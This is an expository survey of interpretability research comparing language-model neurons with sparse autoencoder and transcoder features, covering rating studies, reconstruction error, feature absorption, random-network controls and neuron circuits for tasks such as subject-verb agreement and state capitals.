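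A researcher could also mix the set of things that activate one neuron with false sets assembled from several neurons, then ask raters to find a plausible chain through each set without telling them which sets are real. This control is necessary because annotators in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in random directions as readily as in neurons.

### From images to language

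InceptionV1 is limited evidence about language models. People chose the categories it was trained to recognise, so training directly encourages its last layer to represent things that people can name. A language model has to predict text on any subject, which probably requires many more features, most of them rare, so superposition should be more useful to it. In the SoLU experiments, a clear gain in models with up to 40 layers had mostly disappeared at 64 layers, so gains in smaller models may not carry over to larger ones.

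Claims about language models therefore need evidence from language models. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B supports him, as does Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. For separate reasons, mainly to do with noise, Linsefors doubts that MLP neurons use superposition. None of this shows that the neurons acquired their meanings by growth.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that some researchers remain unpersuaded. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the workings of leading models, and that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's objection would apply even if every neuron were readable. Elhage and colleagues similarly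 wrote in 2022 that researchers who interpreted all of a large model's millions of neurons would still have to combine the descriptions into an account of the whole.

One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". It is a good test case for recursive generalization in language because no obvious chain connects the two phrases. EleutherAI has published copies of the Pythia models from many points in training, so a researcher could check whether the neuron responded to one phrase first and then to a series of intermediate ones. If both responses appeared without such a series, that would be evidence against recursive generalization. Finding out how common packing is would require the same check on a random sample of neurons, including gated neurons in a larger model.

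## Rating neurons against learned features

In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team gave up on redesigning networks to make neurons clear, because it concluded that neurons can have several meanings even when superposition is impossible. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a neuron with two meanings produces a lower loss than a neuron with one. The network has one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron activates only on A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron activates on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

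The team also trained networks whose neurons usually activated one at a time, but these neurons were still polysemantic. It therefore left the network unchanged and used sparse autoencoders to look for units that were easier to interpret. Its comparison of those units with neurons was a major reason researchers turned to learned features.

### Ratings in a one-layer transformer

The network had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Bricken and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations at 8 billion token positions and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features to rebuild them. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Each feature is a direction among the neurons, so it has an output vector too. If dᵢ is the coefficient of neuron i in that direction and vᵢ is the neuron's output vector, then

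feature's output vector = d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + … + d₅₁₂v₅₁₂

One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which he was looking at. He used examples from 11 evenly spaced ranges of activation, not only the top passages. He settled on one interpretation of each unit and awarded up to 14 points: 3 for his confidence, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted, 3 for how well the promoted tokens fitted, and 3 for how specific the interpretation was. He scored 412 ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means he could not form any hypothesis about the unit.

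The gap is large, but the only rater was also an author, and the network was tiny. Its MLP layer had only 512 neurons, so we would expect more mixing there than in a layer of 14,336. The rubric is also based on one interpretation per neuron, so a neuron with two clear functions could lose most of its points.

Features also did better in automated tests. When Claude described each unit and then predicted its activations from the description, features scored significantly higher than neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which tokens a unit promotes, and was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where chance was 50 percent. The second test is more convincing because SAE training uses only the activations, so a dictionary that merely captured patterns in the text would not be expected to match what the network does next.

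### The Arabic feature

Bricken and colleagues also followed individual features from input to output, including one for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where it is strongly active. The feature mostly promotes Arabic characters and fragments of them. When the researchers set it to zero, the network predicted Arabic text less well.

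Nobody would have found this feature by looking at individual neurons. Only one neuron had any Arabic in its top 20 passages, and only in one passage. The neuron that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. At least 27 neurons contributed substantially to the feature's direction. Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model and found that only 8 percent of features were well explained by ten neurons or fewer.

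The researchers chose this feature because Arabic is easy to identify automatically, so the feature is not typical. Its effects were also unusually easy to trace, since a one-layer network has no later layers to complicate them.

### Which neurons the studies used

Bricken and colleagues compared features with actual MLP neurons, measured after the nonlinearity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual stream of Pythia-70M. They scored 150 learned features with the description-and-simulation method of Bills and colleagues, and did the same for four alternatives:

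- the coordinates of the residual stream;
- random directions;
- principal components, the directions along which activations vary most;
- independent components, directions chosen to make their activations as statistically independent as possible.

The learned features scored best in the early layers. By layer 4 they were level with the independent components, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Individual scores varied widely even in the early layers; the first five features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

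The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions. Their main result therefore shows that SAEs find more interpretable directions in the residual stream, but it gives little evidence about MLP neurons. In an appendix they tested MLP layers, where many features scored higher than the neurons but many others never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, so an average over those would leave out most of the dictionary.

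They also found that dictionaries with fewer features than the stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. A better score could therefore mean only that the meaningful directions lie at an angle to the axes, so it is not in itself evidence of superposition.

Templeton and colleagues used MLP neurons as the baseline in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82 percent of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the feature above 0.3, which corresponds to 9 percent of shared variance. Automated descriptions also predicted the activations of 100 random features significantly better than those of 100 random neurons.

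This is the strongest of the three comparisons, but the features describe the residual stream halfway through the model, which combines the output of every earlier layer, while a neuron is one contribution to that stream. Comparisons in gated models should also use separate ratings for each neuron's two poles, as Choi and colleagues did, because with a single rating, two clear meanings would look like one confused one.

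### What the reconstruction leaves out

Unlike the sum over neurons, a dictionary of features leaves some reconstruction error, because SAE training penalizes feature activity and leaves out whatever would increase that penalty more than it reduces the error. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance in activations, so up to 35 percent could be unexplained. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40.

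Papers often report the damage as a percentage:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss under zero ablation. The 4,096-feature dictionary of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79 percent of the loss, and their largest one recovered 94.5 percent. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that such figures give the wrong sense of scale. One reply to his post gives the example of a model whose loss rises from 2 to 3 with the SAE and to 13 with zeros. The SAE recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91 percent, yet a language model whose loss rises from 2 to 3 has become far less capable. Zeroing the residual stream practically destroys the model, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

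Bushnaq prefers to ask how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. He estimates that for most SAEs the answer is between a hundredth and a tenth of the original model's training compute, or less. The best result he knew of, for GPT-4, was at the top of that range. The conversion is rough because it depends on scaling curves that are hard to establish for a particular model. Compute is still the right basis for comparison, because the last small improvements in loss take the most training.

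A low error would not prove that the features are real either. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports that k-means clustering, which replaces each activation vector with the centre of the nearest cluster, explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. Clustering doesn't break a vector into several features, so explained variance alone can't show whether activations are sums of sparse features.

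### Splitting and absorption

The number of features that represent a given kind of text depends on the size of the dictionary. In the one-layer transformer, the 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. A larger dictionary can have separate features for cases that a smaller one represents with a single feature, and the more specific features reconstruct each case better.

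Neurons for hexadecimal numbers also split in the SoLU experiments, but in a larger network. In the SAE experiments only the dictionary grew, so the number of features partly reflects the researcher's choice. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no dictionary size or penalty that stood out. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

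Some splits do follow distinctions that matter to the network. Of the three base64 features, one responded mainly to letters and another to single digits. The token after a single digit cannot begin with another digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two, and the digit feature promotes digits much less. Other splits are harder to judge. One dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The network may treat these as separate cases, since different nouns tend to follow "the" in a physics text. But the sparsity penalty could also produce such splits, because it favours one narrow feature over a combination of two general ones.

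The same preference can damage the general features, a problem called absorption. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the known faults of SAEs. Suppose the network represents "begins with L" and "lion" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, p and q. The activation on the word "lion" is p + q. A dictionary with a feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary whose "lion" feature points along (p + q)/√2 needs only that feature, at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "lion" feature that includes the first letter, and a "begins with L" feature that is inactive on "lion".

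A person reading the passages that activate the "begins with L" feature would see only words beginning with L and would not notice the ones it misses. In a random sample, the Arabic feature also missed five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Neurons can miss cases too, as when one responded to "violet" but not "magenta". Absorption, however, comes from the sparsity penalty, so the gaps it causes may not reflect anything in the network.

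### Different dictionaries from the same data

SAE training starts from random directions, and many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so the starting point influences which dictionary the training produces. Korznikov and colleagues cite a study by Paulo and Belrose that found different features in SAEs trained on the same data.

Bricken and colleagues ran a related test with two transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained a dictionary on each and matched every feature with the most similar one in the other. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched in the same way. The features were more reproducible than the neurons, though a dictionary of 4,096 features also offers more candidates for a match than a layer of 512 neurons. Half the features still had no match above 0.72. Once a network is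 trained, its neurons are fixed, so two researchers will always study the same ones.

Bushnaq raises the deeper possibility that no dictionary is right, even in principle. He imagines a model that represents a thousand animals in 50 dimensions, each standing for an attribute such as size or furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, and others respond to anything furry. A researcher can describe an activation as an animal or as a sum of attributes, but adding the two descriptions together would count everything twice. The circuit for furriness has a thousand small connections if the units are animals, and the circuit for elephants has 50 if the units are attributes.

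One objection is that the attributes are the true basic units, because an animal in this example is just a collection of them. Bushnaq answers that certain combinations still have circuits of their own, which would be very hard to recognise from the attributes alone. If he is right, the problem comes from looking for one set of units for the activations, so it affects neurons too.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

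In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores depend on anything the network has learned. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of copies with random weights. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the chance that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

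In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In a control, the researchers kept the trained network but gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the overlap was not caused by the test giving high scores to everything.

The likely reason is that a random network still keeps words apart. Every "trainers" starts from the same vector, and random layers give similar inputs similar outputs, so an SAE can find a direction for that word. "The word trainers" is then an easy description to write and to apply. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens:

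H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the activation in the feature's top passages. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but not in the random ones, whose features mostly stuck to one or a few tokens. Only the trained networks had features that covered many different words and still fitted their descriptions.

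The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and found many single-word features but almost nothing else they could interpret. According to one answer in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring procedure.

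Korznikov and colleagues kept the network unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values. In another they did the same to the encoder, which determines when each feature activates. In a third, the directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The causal test in the table replaces some features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo" and checks whether the model changes the country it names but not, for example, the language. The results are for layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with a different SAE design in each column.

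| SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The third version also nearly matched the trained SAE on automated descriptions, scoring 0.87 against 0.90. But the name "near random" is misleading, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this SAE could still learn a lot. The versions with truly fixed parts did clearly worse on both measures in the table. With a fixed encoder, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 for their descriptions. The experiment therefore shows that the tests are lenient,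 but it doesn't show that training an SAE achieves nothing.

Automated scores for neurons need the same controls. A neuron in a random network might also respond to a few recognisable words, and a good description of it would not be evidence of learning. The problem is probably less severe than for SAE features, because no second model has searched for directions that are easy to describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder controls, such as rotating a layer's activations at random or using a partly trained network. Rotation is particularly useful for neurons, because if their descriptions score no higher than those of the rotated axes, the scores give no reason to prefer neurons to other directions.

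### Newer designs and partial dictionaries

Many of these results come from early SAEs, and researchers have since changed the design. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features active for each token and needs no penalty on their strength. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, which encourages the small ones to keep general features and should reduce absorption. SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, compares designs on reconstruction, automated descriptions, causal editing and other tests, so a design can't succeed on one measure alone.

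But an SAE can score better on such tests without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common.

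This is a hard test because it packs 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, and real features may be less crowded. But TopK's success in the first setting shows that recovery was possible there, and a researcher could not have told from the variance explained by the other designs that they had failed. The bias towards common features is a particular concern for safety, because a dangerous behaviour may depend on a rare feature.

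A dictionary can be useful without being complete or unique. One reply to Bushnaq accepts that SAEs lose a lot of the model's ability but proposes judging them by how much they help with practical tasks. The third base64 feature is a good example of a useful finding. At first, nobody could say why it was separate from the other two. The researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a string that encodes six spaces, decoded its other top passages, and found that they encoded ordinary text, unlike the top passages of the other two features. The SAE revealed a distinction that no one had thought to look for, and the researchers could check it without trusting the SAE. Korznikov et al. and Heap et al. also present their results as criticism of the tests rather than as proof that SAEs fail.

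### What ratings can decide

Ratings measure how easily a person or a language model can summarise when a unit activates, on given texts and by a given rubric. Learned features scored better than MLP neurons in both Anthropic studies, and the logit test suggests that this advantage extends to outputs in the one-layer model. Some neurons may have scored low because two poles or two functions were treated as one, but this can't explain why no single neuron represented the Arabic feature.

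A summary of when a feature activates can leave its effect unknown. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "ice" and "freezer". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met this test. The share depends on cut-offs the researchers chose, but ablation supported the distinction. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs tested in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, removing a feature that passed changed the score of its main token more than removing a similar feature that failed. Features that fail may still matter, for instance by directing attention, which a list of activating passages would not show.

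Ratings also can't establish that a set of units is the only correct one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well. The architecture fixes what the neurons are, which removes part of the problem, but one neuron can still have several plausible descriptions.

An average rating per unit also leaves out how many units a full description needs. Suppose each of the 512 neurons in the one-layer transformer had three meanings. A list of those meanings would have 1,536 entries and describe the whole layer. The dictionary has 4,096 features, so even with one meaning each, its list would be more than twice as long, and it would still miss 21 percent of the layer's effect on the loss. Each feature's entry would be easier to read, but which description is better for a particular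 prediction also depends on how many entries each one needs.

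## Counting the units a prediction needs

A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a dictionary can have as many features, but explaining one prediction requires only those that matter to it. To count them, researchers remove units and measure how much the prediction changes. The counts range from a handful of neurons to more than 280,000. Much of this difference comes from what the model must preserve after the removal, which may be a single choice between "is" and "are" or its performance on all the text in a sample.

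### Keeping only the strongest activations

The simplest test keeps the strongest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. Tigges and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model whose neurons they also described. In each layer, the model's router picks experts (groups of neurons) for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total, and they kept the 320 that activated most strongly. Setting the other 92.2 percent of activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

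If the loss was originally 2, a rise of 2.9 percent takes it to 2.058 and increases perplexity by about 6 percent. That is a small average increase, but predictions could still be much worse in a few places. The average loss would rise by the same amount if the loss doubled on 2.9 percent of typical tokens and stayed the same on all the others.

Reasoning seems to be one of the places where weak activations matter. Tigges and colleagues restored it by adding back what they call "double-negative" activations. The term fits a gated neuron whose gate and up products are both negative, which gives a weak positive activation. Ranking activations by strength will usually discard these.

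*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows a neuron's four sign combinations separately, because their functions sometimes differ a lot. A weak double-negative activation may therefore have a different function, rather than a weaker version of the neuron's main one. Next-token loss is also an insensitive test of reasoning, because one wrong step can make a long answer wrong. If pruning added a 1 percent chance of error to each of 100 steps, the model would make at least one extra error in about 63 percent of its answers.

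The figure of 92.2 percent also leaves out the neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router picks. Tigges and colleagues did not prune it. inneratom-ai calculates that, with the shared expert included, the pruned model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share that the model needs to 12 percent, with the same limit on the rise in loss.

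### More neurons in larger models

To test whether the result holds in other models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. The models had 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons. The table gives the results for the dense families.

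| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. The families cover different size ranges, which explains some of the variation in the last column. The number of neurons needed always grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

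The falling share is consistent with the idea that neurons in larger models are more specialised. But the number of neurons matters more to someone trying to explain a prediction, and 286,000 is far too many to read. In the largest Gemma 3, which has 62 layers, that is about 4,600 neurons per layer at each token.

The comparison probably holds large models to a stricter standard. Their loss is lower, so 2.9 percent of it is a smaller amount. Small improvements also take the most training when the loss is already low, as Bushnaq argued about SAEs, so the same percentage can represent a larger drop in ability in a large model. This may explain some of the rise in the number of neurons needed. The count also depends on ranking neurons by activation, which ignores the length of a neuron's output vector and whether the prediction is sensitive to that vector.

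Results from mixture-of-experts models may not carry over to dense ones. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) used probes limited to a few neurons and found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers. The gap was wider in models that route each token through a smaller fraction of their experts.

The router may explain some of the expert neurons' apparent selectivity. An expert neuron only receives the tokens that the router sends it, and if these are similar, the neuron's activations will look selective whatever the neuron does. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by k-means clustering, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may be different, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing. inneratom-ai has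 not yet run the check on that model.

### Measuring a circuit

Preserving every prediction in a text is a demanding standard. Most circuit studies choose one behaviour and look for the units that produce it. Subject-verb agreement is a common choice because a researcher can change the subject from singular to plural without changing the rest of the sentence. The standard benchmark has four kinds of sentence.

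| Sentence | Next word | Changed sentence | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

Let m be the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the same verb in the wrong form. Researchers measure m in the full model, with only the circuit working, with everything except the circuit working, and with none of the units working. They usually switch units off by mean ablation. Two scores then describe the circuit:

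faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m in the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m in the full model − m with nothing)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with every unit removed. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves m at 1, its completeness is 0.25, and other units can evidently do part of the same job. Completeness matters when units are redundant, because a faithful circuit can leave out a second one that works equally well.

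### The earlier case for features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this benchmark for circuits made of SAE features. In its circuits, some features detect the subject's number and others promote a singular or plural verb. Fewer than 100 features and other nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. Crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features in the circuits as more interpretable than randomly chosen features.

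Features gave circuits that were both small and readable, which looked like strong evidence in their favor. But Arora and colleagues noted that the "neurons" in such comparisons were usually output coordinates of the MLP layer. The crowdworkers' low ratings may therefore not apply to neurons themselves.

Transcoders offered another argument for features. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them to imitate MLP layers by minimising

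‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and f₁, f₂ and so on are its feature activations. If dᵢ is the output direction of feature i, and eⱼ is the input vector of feature j in a later layer, then feature i directly contributes

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of feature j. Only fᵢ depends on the text. The product dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed, so it describes the connection between the two features on every text. An SAE doesn't allow this separation, because the path from a feature before an MLP layer to one after it runs through all the neurons in between, and their slopes change with the text. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence and not know whether it would do so in another.

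In one test of the fixed connections, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify a feature in GPT-2 small without seeing any text that activated it. They traced its inputs back to features for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. The passages that activated it most confirmed the guess, with examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". A correct prediction made before reading the passages is better evidence than a label chosen afterward. But neurons also have fixed connections, since one can multiply a neuron's output vector by the input vectors of a later neuron, so transcoders have a clearer advantage here over SAEs than over neurons.

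Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoder features with neurons on a task in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number greater than 37. They ranked the features and the neurons of one important layer by how much their activations varied over 100 such prompts, then kept only the highest-ranked ones. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, but it took many more neurons to reach the same level.

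The advantage held for up to 23 features. The 24th raised all the possible year endings about equally, and including it sharply reduced performance. Even without that feature, the transcoder did not recover the model's full performance. Ranking by variation is also a crude way to choose neurons, because an activation can vary a lot with little effect on the answer. A better ranking might have found a smaller set of neurons, but the experiment did not include one.

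### Integrated gradients and RelP

An attribution method that overlooks important neurons will make a circuit look larger than it needs to be. Integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, averages the slope of m over several steps instead of measuring it once. In a test with paired sentences, the steps run from a′, the neuron's activation on the changed sentence, to a, its activation on the original one:

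score = (a − a′) × (average of ∂m/∂a over the steps)

Suppose m = a² and the activation a goes from 0 to 3, so the true change in m is 9. The slope at 3 is 6, so an estimate from that slope alone is 3 × 6 = 18, twice the true change. Averaging the slope over ten steps gives 3.3, for a score of 3 × 3.3 = 9.9. More steps would bring the score closer to 9. But ten steps take ten backward passes, and the scores can be noisy in deep models.

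*RelP* (2025) describes a method that needs only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues developed it independently at about the same time. It has four steps:

1. Run the model normally and store its internal values.
2. For the backward pass, treat some of those values as constants. These are the attention weights, the number by which each normalisation step divides, and the factor by which SiLU multiplies its input.
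3. Halve the gradient wherever two varying quantities multiply each other, as the gate and up products do in a gated neuron.
4. Multiply each neuron's change in activation, a − a′, by the resulting slope.

An example shows why the halving is needed. If a neuron has a gate product of 2 and an up product of −1.5, SiLU multiplies the gate product by 0.88, which RelP treats as fixed, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × −1.5 = −2.64. Multiplying either product by its slope gives −2.64, so the two scores add up to −5.28, twice the activation. Halving them makes their sum equal the activation, and the scores then keep the same total as they pass back from layer to layer.

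RelP changes only how researchers estimate importance. They still test the chosen circuit on the original model, so an inaccurate estimate can lead them to choose a poor circuit but can't improve its test results. On SAE features in Pythia-70M, *RelP* reports circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients.

Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a benchmark for larger components: attention heads and whole MLP layers. The score is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes. RelP scored 0.08, the same as a simpler gradient method, while random selection scored 0.74. RelP's advantage may therefore be specific to small units such as neurons.

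### Agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues used these tools to repeat the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of sentence, they ranked units on 300 pairs, took the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and measured its faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs. They compared several kinds of unit, including features from SAEs with eight times as many features as the layer has outputs.

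The choice of where to measure the MLP layer made the largest difference. Circuits of neurons, measured before the down projection (the layer's last matrix), were about 100 times smaller than similarly scoring circuits of output coordinates. We would expect this if the neuron axes are a privileged basis.

Integrated gradients still gave slightly smaller circuits for SAE features than for neurons, but RelP closed that gap. About 200 neurons, roughly 0.04 percent of the model's 458,752, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons could be lower.

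The SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error as one more unit if its score was high enough. That single unit can contain a whole vector of unexplained activity, whereas a circuit of neurons has no such remainder, so equal counts understate how well the neurons did.

Arora and colleagues found that neurons remained the most compact units when they ranked units using only the original sentences, without the changed versions, and when they ablated to zero instead of to the average. In the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates and competitive with SAE circuits. Training a wider SAE made little difference. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a sparse circuit also captures most of the agreement behaviour in Pythia-1B. Pythia's neurons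 are ungated, so small circuits for agreement do not depend on gating.

The neurons' positions also make sense. In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were mostly in the middle layers and responded to the noun's number. Those at "cars", just before the verb, were in late layers and concerned the verb's form. Many of the neurons' automated descriptions mentioned number, tense or agreement, although the researchers had chosen the neurons without looking at the descriptions.

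The 200 neurons account for the choice between "has" and "have", which is a small part of what the model computes at that point, and they produce the verb only in combination with the rest of the model. The test ablates other neurons but leaves attention working, and attention has to carry the subject's number to the end of the phrase. Mean ablation also preserves the other neurons' average contribution, such as raising the probability that a verb comes next.

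### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues studied a prediction with an intermediate step by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5 percent of the combined value of the five highest logits, except for 12 that they excluded by hand. From the remaining 257 neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions.

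The 23 neurons fell into six groups, for "capital", "state", Dallas, Texas, naming a capital, and naming Austin. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found the same categories in another model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. The two methods thus identified similar steps, and the neuron method did not require training a second model.

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state.

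One neuron pole, L23/N8079-, had a large effect by itself. Its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its strength between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of this kind. For most of the questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, as if the model had completed the first step and stopped.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures such effects using the logit of the final answer minus the logit of the intermediate one. The effect is the drop in this margin divided by its original size. If the margin between "Austin" and "Texas" goes from 3 to −1, the effect is 4/3. Any value above 1 means that the intermediate answer now has a higher logit than the final one.

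These experiments are good evidence that the model represents the state on the way to the capital and that single neurons can affect the second step. But 257 neurons passed the threshold, and the diagram covers only 23, which were chosen because they were easy to interpret. The six groups do not explain what the other 234 contribute. The researchers also chose the multiplier for each group from a wide range, including some that may push a neuron to values it never reaches on normal text.

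### Neurons that work together on many prompts

A circuit study starts with a task that someone has chosen, and people tend to choose tasks that they expect to understand. Shilov and colleagues instead searched for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses repeatedly, and only then asked what the groups do. Their method works as follows:

1. For each of ten million prompts, score every neuron at the last token and keep the top five in each of the first 30 layers. The score is the absolute value of a × ∂log p/∂a, where p is the probability of the model's top next token.
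2. Link two neurons if they appear in the same prompt's lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into communities, and repeat this at six levels of detail.
4. On ten million new prompts, test each community by zeroing it, by zeroing the other neurons in the same layers, and by zeroing both.

A community passes the test on a prompt if removing the community changes the prediction substantially, removing all the neurons in its layers also does, and keeping only the community largely preserves the prediction.

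This search found the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed, 99.7 percent ended in "an". The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, but the next-token probabilities hardly changed when the researchers kept only these six neurons and four of the neurons that matter on many kinds of prompt. The median KL divergence was 0.053, compared with 3.15 when they also removed the six.

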